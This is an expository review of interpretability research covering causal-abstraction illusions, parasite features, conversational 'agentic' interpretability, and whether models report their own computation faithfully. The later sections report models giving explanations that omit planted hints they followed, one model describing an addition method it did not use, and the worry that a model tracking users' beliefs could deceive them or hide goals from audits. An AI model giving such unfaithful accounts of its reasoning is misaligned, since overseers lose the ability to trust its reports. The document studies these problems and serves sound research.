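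Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over the first and second units:

$$\tilde{h} = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The network outputs 5, as it would if the patched direction stored its input. But the information about the source came only from the first unit, the effect on the output came only from the second, and nothing in the network connects the two.

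MLP blocks have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, a block's second matrix reduces 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names in the indirect object task. They searched the MLP block at layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and the residual stream just after it, which the position signal has to pass through.

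| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

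A reduction of more than 100% reverses the model's average preference. The MLP direction achieves nearly half of that, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction also eliminates most of its effect, whereas doing the same to the residual stream direction changes its effect very little. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the results. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

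In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can easily have a component in those directions. They apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which clearly carries the input. Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

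This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole subspace that the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. So neither version of the test can separate the two cases in the copying network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

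The criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. The other measure can be large even when nothing important has changed. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated such criticism, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three with this effect would together change the answer. Their defence of an experiment on factual recall is weaker, because they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction is consistent with an algorithm that always returns the source's answer.

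The two sides largely agree about where the position signal is. Wu and colleagues also find it in the residual stream, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%, and hardly at all in the MLP block. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The two sides disagree about how to describe the MLP direction. One could say that the block contains two position signals that normally cancel out and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect such a direction in almost every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task. Their view seems better for someone who wants to know what the network ordinarily does, although the direction still correctly describes how the network responds to an unusual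 activation.

Researchers can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of an MLP block, and the edit can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction that rely on that direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

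### When the map does the algorithm's work

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. If the map can be any one-to-one function that reaches every possible activation (a bijection), then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

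- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

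The assumptions suggest why this is possible. If every input has its own activation, the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, looks up the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores that value in a separate coordinate. In the adding example, where $S = a + b$, the map could translate the activation for (1, 2, 3) into "$S = 3$, $c = 3$", with some extra information to distinguish it from (2, 1, 3). An interchange intervention changes this to "$S = 9$, $c = 3$". The inverse map then only has to return an activation that makes the network output 12, and by assumption there is one. The network itself never has to add $a$ and $b$. The theorem does not apply to the right-first network because that network gives some different inputs the same activations.

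A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore also trained maps, using reversible neural networks, and scored them on held-out data. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, using an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. The IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, though the two smallest can't do the task even after training. A random network also reached an IIA of over 80% on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. The experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

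Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and was close to perfect only after full training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. On the pairs of objects, though, only the linear scores fell in the third layer. The non-linear map may have found information there that the linear one missed, or it may have done the computation itself, and IIA can't distinguish these cases. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because a strict limit on the map can hide real variables, but relaxing it can create false ones.

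The linear limit may matter little in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is some reassurance, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would probably miss such cases. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that suggest at least some concepts are encoded non-linearly.

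### A neuron for gender that seems to control verbs

A linear map can also create a false variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron's activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The subject's gender shouldn't determine whether the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" or "are".

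We can see how a map could suggest otherwise by giving the model some simple numbers. Let $g$ be the activation of the gender neuron and $n$ the activation along a direction that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Since "man" and "woman" are both singular, their activations $(g, n)$ are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now take the invertible linear map

$$\phi(g, n) = (g,\; n - g)$$

For "man", this gives (−1, 0). If we take the first coordinate from "woman" and leave the second unchanged, we get (1, 0). Translating back gives $g = 1$ and $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the model now outputs "are". This happens because the map stores the verb's number relative to gender, so raising $g$ by 2 while keeping $n - g$ fixed also raises $n$ by 2.

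A rotation has less freedom because it has to use the same direction to extract information from the source and to change the base. Patching along the direction halfway between $g$ and $n$ would move "man" only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the neuron's values were −2 and +2, the same patch would produce (0, 1) and the answer "are", so ordinary DAS can also give a misleading result.

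Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to how much each group varies and how far the output has to move. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions. The separating direction can be one that the model uses for something else, unlike the disconnected part in Makelov and colleagues' example. The model may also use the steering direction on other inputs, so that direction needn't be dormant.

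To test this in real models, they trained a map that first rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear map to just two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number much more strongly than a rotation did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best patch shifted the odds towards the intended verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both factors were around 12. This may be because rotations alone found a parasite there, which would be more worrying for existing work.

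The second experiment tested a more plausible hypothesis than the idea that gender controls verb number. Its variable, the carry in addition, came from an interpretability benchmark. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, then patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems. Searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found one at layer 20 that worked on held-out problems.

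Three checks suggest that this variable is a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to different points in the two learned dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, a genuine variable, singular prompts already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produced plural verbs. They also ablated the two dimensions, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random pairs. If the model relied on the two dimensions for carrying, many more answers should have been wrong.

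The third check is the most convincing. The map was trained to use the carry to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each number. No sensible addition algorithm adds 7 because there is a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this variable for carrying.

Llama could still have a carry variable, represented non-linearly or in a place these checks didn't cover. The ablation result is also uncertain, because self-repair could have hidden the damage. And Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently. Perpendicular directions suggest independence, but a model could also process directions separately when they aren't perpendicular.

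### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether these false variables are rare and the right explanation usually stands out, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated every circuit in it, ran each as a separate network, and found 85 that gave all the right answers.

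They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, keeping only interpretations that were consistent with its activations and those of its inputs. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. A single neuron can have several. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any activation above 0 counts as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

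Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. Both had alignments with an IIA of 100%, for a total of 159 after excluding those that were just narrower versions of others.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

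These counts may not apply directly to language models. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from a little noise, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Some of the rival interpretations also seem to be partial descriptions of the same thing, as with the neuron that counts its true inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A model trained on a huge variety of text may be even more constrained. But it also has far more parts that an explanation could use, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

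### What would make the test harder to fool

Researchers can test how well the chosen map scores when there is nothing to find, either by running the same search on a randomly initialised network or by searching for an effect that makes no sense, such as a carry that adds 7. If the score is almost as high, the original score is weak evidence that the network uses the variable. This test is a more practical precaution than limiting the map, because the right limit depends on how the network represents the variable, which is often what researchers are trying to find out.

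Testing on held-out inputs is necessary and would have exposed directions that fit only a single pair of facts, but it isn't sufficient. The MLP direction in GPT-2, the non-linear maps in random Pythia models and the parasite features all worked on held-out examples. New tasks are a harder test because a real variable should affect everything that depends on it. If the extra neuron supplied the subject's gender to the language model, patching it should also change a later "he" to "she". It wouldn't, because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

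Researchers can also check which pathway the patch uses by removing the part of the direction that later components ignore, ablating what remains, and comparing the patch with replacing the whole activation. None of these checks is decisive alone. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so a larger effect is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an illusion. Checking that the edit is a normal size is not enough either. A patch along one direction never changes the activation by more than the natural difference between the two activations, yet it can still turn on a dormant pathway.

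The best evidence comes from finding out how the network computes and uses the variable. For the residual stream direction, Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to it. They also calculated, without using DAS, which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These findings connect the variable to components that produce it and components that use it. A similar account of the carry would identify the parts of Llama that determine whether the units add up to more than 9, and then show that later parts use the result to choose the tens digit.

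Such evidence would rule out many explanations, but more than one might remain. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to include a causal justification for leaving out any component. They also recommend judging explanations by several criteria instead of a single score.

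Researchers could also accept several explanations, provided that each lets them predict and control the network's behaviour well enough for its purpose. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to steer a chatbot may not care whether a direction works through a normally dormant pathway.

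How far this view holds depends on which predictions count. An explanation based on the carry direction in Llama predicts the effect of patching that direction but not of removing it. Two circuits for XOR may give identical answers when each runs alone, but if they use different neurons and each is proposed as what the full network relies on, they lead to different predictions about which neurons the network can do without. When explanations differ in this way, a further experiment could show that one of them is wrong, which isn't the case for the two formulations of mechanics.

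## How do a person and an AI system build an explanation together?

In interactive explanation, the person who wants to understand something takes part throughout, and their question may change along the way. By contrast, a researcher who traces a circuit or tests a causal model decides what to explain, does the work and then presents the result.

### How the question changes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and similar animals. "Because it has eight legs" is a good answer for someone who wonders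 why a picture was labeled "spider" and not "beetle", but it doesn't help someone who was thinking of an octopus. Explanations are also selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and social, because people fit what they say to what they think the listener believes.

Listeners rarely say what they believe or which contrast they have in mind, so finding out can take several turns. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant why a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The assistant replies that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The person knew that, but had expected Houston because it is much bigger. The assistant explains that the prompt asks for the capital, and shows that the model does answer "Houston" when asked for the largest city. The person asks whether the model would also get the capital right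 for a tiny town in Texas. The assistant tries a few, and it does. The person then wonders whether the model works out the state first or has simply memorised an answer for each town. More prompts won't settle this, so the assistant would have to change the model's activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California.

This conversation moves from geography to the model's behaviour and then to its internal computation. The person couldn't have asked the last question at the start, because it arose from the earlier answers. But someone who stopped after the first answer might feel they understood the model when they had only heard a fact about Texas. In any experiment on interactive explanation, it is therefore worth checking whether participants learned about the subject, the model's behaviour or its internal computation.

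Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, call this process co-construction. The explainer monitors what the listener understands and adjusts the explanation to it, which they call scaffolding. Let $C_t$ be the listener's understanding at time $t$. The explainer can't observe it directly, so they form an estimate $M(C_t)$ from the listener's questions, answers and other signals. They compare this estimate with $G_t$, what they want the listener to understand, and choose their next step to reduce the difference

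$$\Delta\big(G_t,\, M(C_t)\big)$$

The goal can also change during the conversation. In the Dallas example, the listener helps build the explanation twice. Their remark about Houston corrects the assistant's estimate of what they know, and their question about memorising changes the goal.

Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people made eight times as many errors on a joint task when they couldn't monitor each other. The task wasn't an explanation, however, and they say researchers still need to check whether such findings apply to explanations. The formula also shows where an explanation can fail. The explainer may misjudge what the listener understands, or judge it correctly and respond badly. Nothing in the cycle tests whether $G_t$ is true, so an assistant could reduce the difference to zero by leading someone to a false account of a neural network.

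### Agentic interpretability

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models act as explainers to help people understand them. Their approach has three defining properties. The model takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion the user hasn't noticed or suggesting what to look at next. The explanation develops over several turns. The model also works out what the user knows and uses this to help the user understand the model better.

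An AI system's picture of the user can be implicit, as when a chatbot adjusts its explanation because the user said earlier that they knew nothing about gravitational waves. It can also be explicit, such as a graph of what the user has understood and what still confuses them. A system with neither would have to guess what to explain or cover everything at great length.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, their term for methods that open up the network, such as circuit analysis. Researchers usually want explanations for a further purpose such as debugging, but Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable models. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model is trained on the whole history of an AI project, including failed experiments and the developers' discussions.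 Developers could question it about past work, and it could point out patterns they had overlooked.

Kim and colleagues also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while ablating its connections or amplifying its activations, and ask it to explain what had changed. They report no experiment, but compare the idea to brain surgery in which the patient stays awake and talks to the surgeons. In the Dallas example, researchers might replace the Texas features with California ones and ask the model which state it had used to find its answer. If it answered "Sacramento" but said it had used Texas, its explanation would conflict with the intervention.

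Kim and colleagues hope that a deceptive model would struggle to keep its story consistent with such evidence. That seems plausible for a model that knows what the researchers have changed. But a mismatch wouldn't prove deception, since an honest model might give its usual explanation because it has no access to the altered activations. The method would work best if models could report accurately on their own computation, and whether they can is an open question.

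### Asking about a model's behaviour

The best-known test of explanation by conversation is TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about a model trained on tables of data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), before today's chatbots. A language model translates each question into a short program, and the system runs the program and puts the result into a prepared sentence. A user might ask what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel replies that the share with predicted diabetes would rise from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask how important BMI is "for that group" without defining the group again.

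Because the language model never writes the answer, it can't make up a result. It can still mistranslate the question, and then the user gets a correct answer to a different question. On reworded questions about the diabetes data, the best translator produced exactly the right program 76.8% of the time.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five questions with one system and five similar questions with the other.

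| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

If we count unanswered questions as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question, across both groups, was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

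The participants learned about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. The diabetes model was a set of decision trees, not a neural network, and TalkToModel explained it by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. The participants could also use the system while they answered, so the scores mostly measure how easily they could look things up. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single patient, which took several steps to answer there. A stricter test would take both systems away and ask people to predict the model's output for new patients, as Barez and colleagues recommend for explanations in general.

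A conversation about a model can also fail for lack of words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models have different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate about them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and collected questions that ended by asking for an answer described by that word. They paired each question with a response that had a particular property, such as being one sentence long. They then trained only the vector for the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged.

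They then asked the model what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. To check the reply, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained. If $b$ is the model's usual score for a property, $t$ the score of the training examples and $x$ the score with the new prompt, the share of the gap that the prompt closes is

$$\frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

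One of the synonyms that Gemma gave for the one-sentence word was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" moved the average about 65% of the way to that length. It also cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

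| Property | New word | Model's longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Deliberately wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions usually produced the right behaviour, but the one for frequent use of "like" mostly didn't, so each description needs checking. From one that passes, we learn about the model's behaviour, but not how it computes a flattering answer, or even whether the description and the new word work in the same way. The study also involved no human learners, which matters because a word such as "lack" can influence two models as intended and still mislead any person who reads it.

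### Teaching people a subject

Agentic interpretability assumes that language models can monitor a listener and adjust to them. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They analysed data from 277 participants, each of whom spent up to 15 minutes learning about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. For some participants, the prompt just told the model to explain the topic. For the others, it also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use them.

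The tests afterwards followed a distinction that *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023; XAI is explainable AI) makes between comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. For example, someone may comprehend that a short program prints the song "99 Bottles" without being able to make it start at 77.

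Participants rated the model with the detailed prompt as more co-constructive than the one with the simple prompt (4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7) and sent it more messages, but they didn't learn significantly more. Their comprehension scores averaged 74.6% with the detailed prompt and 75.1% with the simple one, and their enabledness scores averaged 69.5% and 67.0%.

The model asked more questions to check what people knew, but it was less good at using the answers. In 14 conversations with the detailed prompt, participants signalled that they hadn't understood something, so the explanations should then have become simpler. On one measure of text complexity, the explanations became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. Fichtel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misjudged what people understood or had judged it correctly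 but failed to adapt.

The averages also don't show that, with the detailed prompt, fewer people had middling comprehension scores and more did very well or very badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that co-construction helps some people, but if so, it may also have hurt others. These results come from a 2024 model, and newer ones may adapt better. The participants were also learning about sleep or black holes, not about Llama, so even a large gain wouldn't have shown that a model can help people understand the model itself.

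A chess study came closer to that, because it drew its lessons from a network's activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They represented a concept as a direction in its activations and searched for the sparsest vector that met a set of conditions for it. They checked the method on familiar chess themes. When they amplified the vectors, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on those themes, so the vectors influenced its moves.

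They then looked for concepts that people might not know. They kept a vector only if it contained information that was characteristic of AlphaZero's games and not of human games, and if another AI system could learn the concept from examples. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

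| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour weakened Black's pawns, which mattered many moves later. The grandmaster called this "clever" after seeing the solution.

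All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the numbers are small and the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have got used to the format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

The grandmasters learned about chess, and perhaps how to predict AlphaZero's play. The concepts came from AlphaZero's internal computation, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so the ideas they formed could differ from what the vectors represent. They also couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can talk, find out what a player already understands and choose puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone.

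### Showing activations during a chat

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, gave ordinary users a view of a model's activations while they talked to it. Their interface tracks six traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each trait, they took the average activation over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that showed its opposite. If $v$ is the resulting vector and $a$ the activation at the end of the user's latest message, the score is

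$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Moving from the average unempathetic response to the average empathetic one raises the empathy score by 1. The interface then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits. The score is available before the model starts to reply.

The 246 participants chatted with one of two characters for ten minutes without seeing any scores, and then with the other. In the second session, one group again saw no scores, a second saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message, along with a history of the scores. Participants then rated the chatbot on all six traits, and Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with the average scores from the activations. The two groups with charts were 0.36 standard deviations more accurate than the group without, and the group with the live chart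 was 0.32 standard deviations more accurate than the group with the fixed one. People who saw no chart in either session became more confident that they could predict the model, though they were no more accurate.

These gains are modest and hard to interpret, because participants with the live chart saw the same scores that later served as the right answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, since they had to judge the whole conversation. But participants could have estimated an average from the chart and its history without understanding the model any better.

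One participant ignored the live chart, judged the chatbot by what it wrote, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counts this as a large error because the activation score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. But the replies did read as supportive, and the score may have been wrong. Karny and colleagues had validated the scores on instructions that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 10, where the fit was very good ($R^2$ of at least 0.90 for every trait). This doesn't guarantee that the scores are right in a conversation about making friends.

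Of these studies, this one comes closest to teaching people about a model's internals. But the participants learned to estimate six readings from the activations, not how the model turns those activations into a reply. As with any probe, the scores may also track information that the model doesn't use.

Other tools connect a conversation to methods that examine a network in more depth. In *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the user's question, a router sends it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the system returns an explanation with an interactive chart. If such an assistant had a tool for causal interventions, it could answer the last question in the Dallas conversation by running an experiment.

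The back-and-forth can also happen without a person. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* uses language model agents to explain the features of sparse autoencoders. Most automated methods try to explain a feature only once, but these agents propose an explanation, write new text to test it, check whether the feature is active and revise the explanation. This improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% on features that are hard to interpret. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to parallels between ideas. The agents can use the model's internal activations to prove an explanation wrong, which a human listener often can't do. But they don't monitor a listener, so they don't check whether the finished explanation makes sense to a particular person.

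### Objections to explaining by conversation

Agentic interpretability depends on the model cooperating. A model that keeps track of what a user knows is also well placed to find false statements that the user will believe. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend inspective methods for safety-critical work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They add that most advanced models in 2025 didn't consistently deceive people in severe, overt ways, so researchers should develop conversational methods while this is still the case. Even so, conversation remains least reliable where people most need a reliable explanation. A partial remedy is to avoid relying on the model's own account, as TalkToModel did by running the diabetes model for every number it reported.

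A conversation may also leave out something important. Kim and colleagues concede that it is an inefficient way to find every part of a mechanism. This is somewhat less of a problem because, as Miller found, people rarely want a complete list of causes. But someone who has never heard of sycophancy won't ask about it. A model that takes the initiative could raise the subject, which is one of the better arguments for that part of the proposal, though this again depends on the model cooperating.

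Researchers can share a circuit diagram, criticise it and test it again, but two people who talk to the same model may come away with different explanations and no written record to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which the user could help to correct. A summary would make disagreements visible, but it would probably repeat any mistakes the model made in the conversation. A record of the programs or interventions behind each answer would be more useful, because other people could run them again.

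Evaluation is the hardest problem. In a conversation, the user's replies determine what the model explains next, so the user is part of the method under test. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes results hard to reproduce, because people differ in what they know and ask, and small wording changes can alter a model's answers. Randomised studies are still possible, as Fichtel and Karny and their colleagues showed, but they need many participants, and an average can hide that a method helps some people and confuses others.

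Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human users where appropriate, while still measuring whether real people do better at some task, such as debugging a model. Simulated users would be much cheaper, but they may understand things that people don't. For example, two language models took "lack" to mean brevity, which a human reader would not. Schut and colleagues likewise selected chess concepts that another AI system could learn, and warn that teaching people may be quite different.

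## Can a model give a true account of its own computation?

Agentic interpretability needs models that can explain themselves accurately. A language model will nearly always produce an explanation when asked, but a fluent explanation may not be based on the computation it describes. For example, when asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method it hadn't used.

### Guesses, predictions and reports

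Suppose a model answers "Austin" to the Dallas question and then gives the explanation that it first identified the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions suggest that this explanation would be true. But anyone who knows some geography could have given it after reading the question and the answer, so it might just be a correct guess. The model might also have learned how it usually handles such questions and based the explanation on that. Or the "Texas" features that led to the answer might also have caused the explanation.

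| Possible origin of the self-report | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A guess from the visible text | An observer who sees only the text gives an equally accurate account |
| Knowledge of the model's own habits | The model predicts its behaviour on new inputs better than an equally capable outsider does |
| The internal state that the report describes | Changing that state while the text stays the same changes the report to match, and a comparable change to something else doesn't |

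Binder and colleagues found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another equally capable model can predict it, so its predictions are not mere guesses. But *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that this finding leaves open whether the cause of a particular answer influences the explanation that follows. People can likewise know that they are impatient without knowing why they snapped at someone this morning.

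### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues later tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models mentioned a planted hint in only a minority of the cases where they used it.

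Eftekharizadeh repeated the test on small open models with 2,116 questions. Each question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct, but that option was always wrong. After the model answered, Eftekharizadeh asked it why it had chosen its answer.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's wrong option | Explanations that mention the expert |
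|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, so some might have mentioned the expert if they had been longer. A search for missed mentions found only eight among 8,464 explanations, though seven of those had been cut off just before the relevant word. Qwen3-8B could mention the expert, but did so less often when it had followed the hint (3.1% of explanations) than when it had resisted it (16.7%).

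Someone who reads only an explanation that omits the hint will be wrong about what caused the model's answer. But we can't tell from the omission whether the computation that produced the explanation ignored the hint or used it without naming it, because the text would look the same either way.

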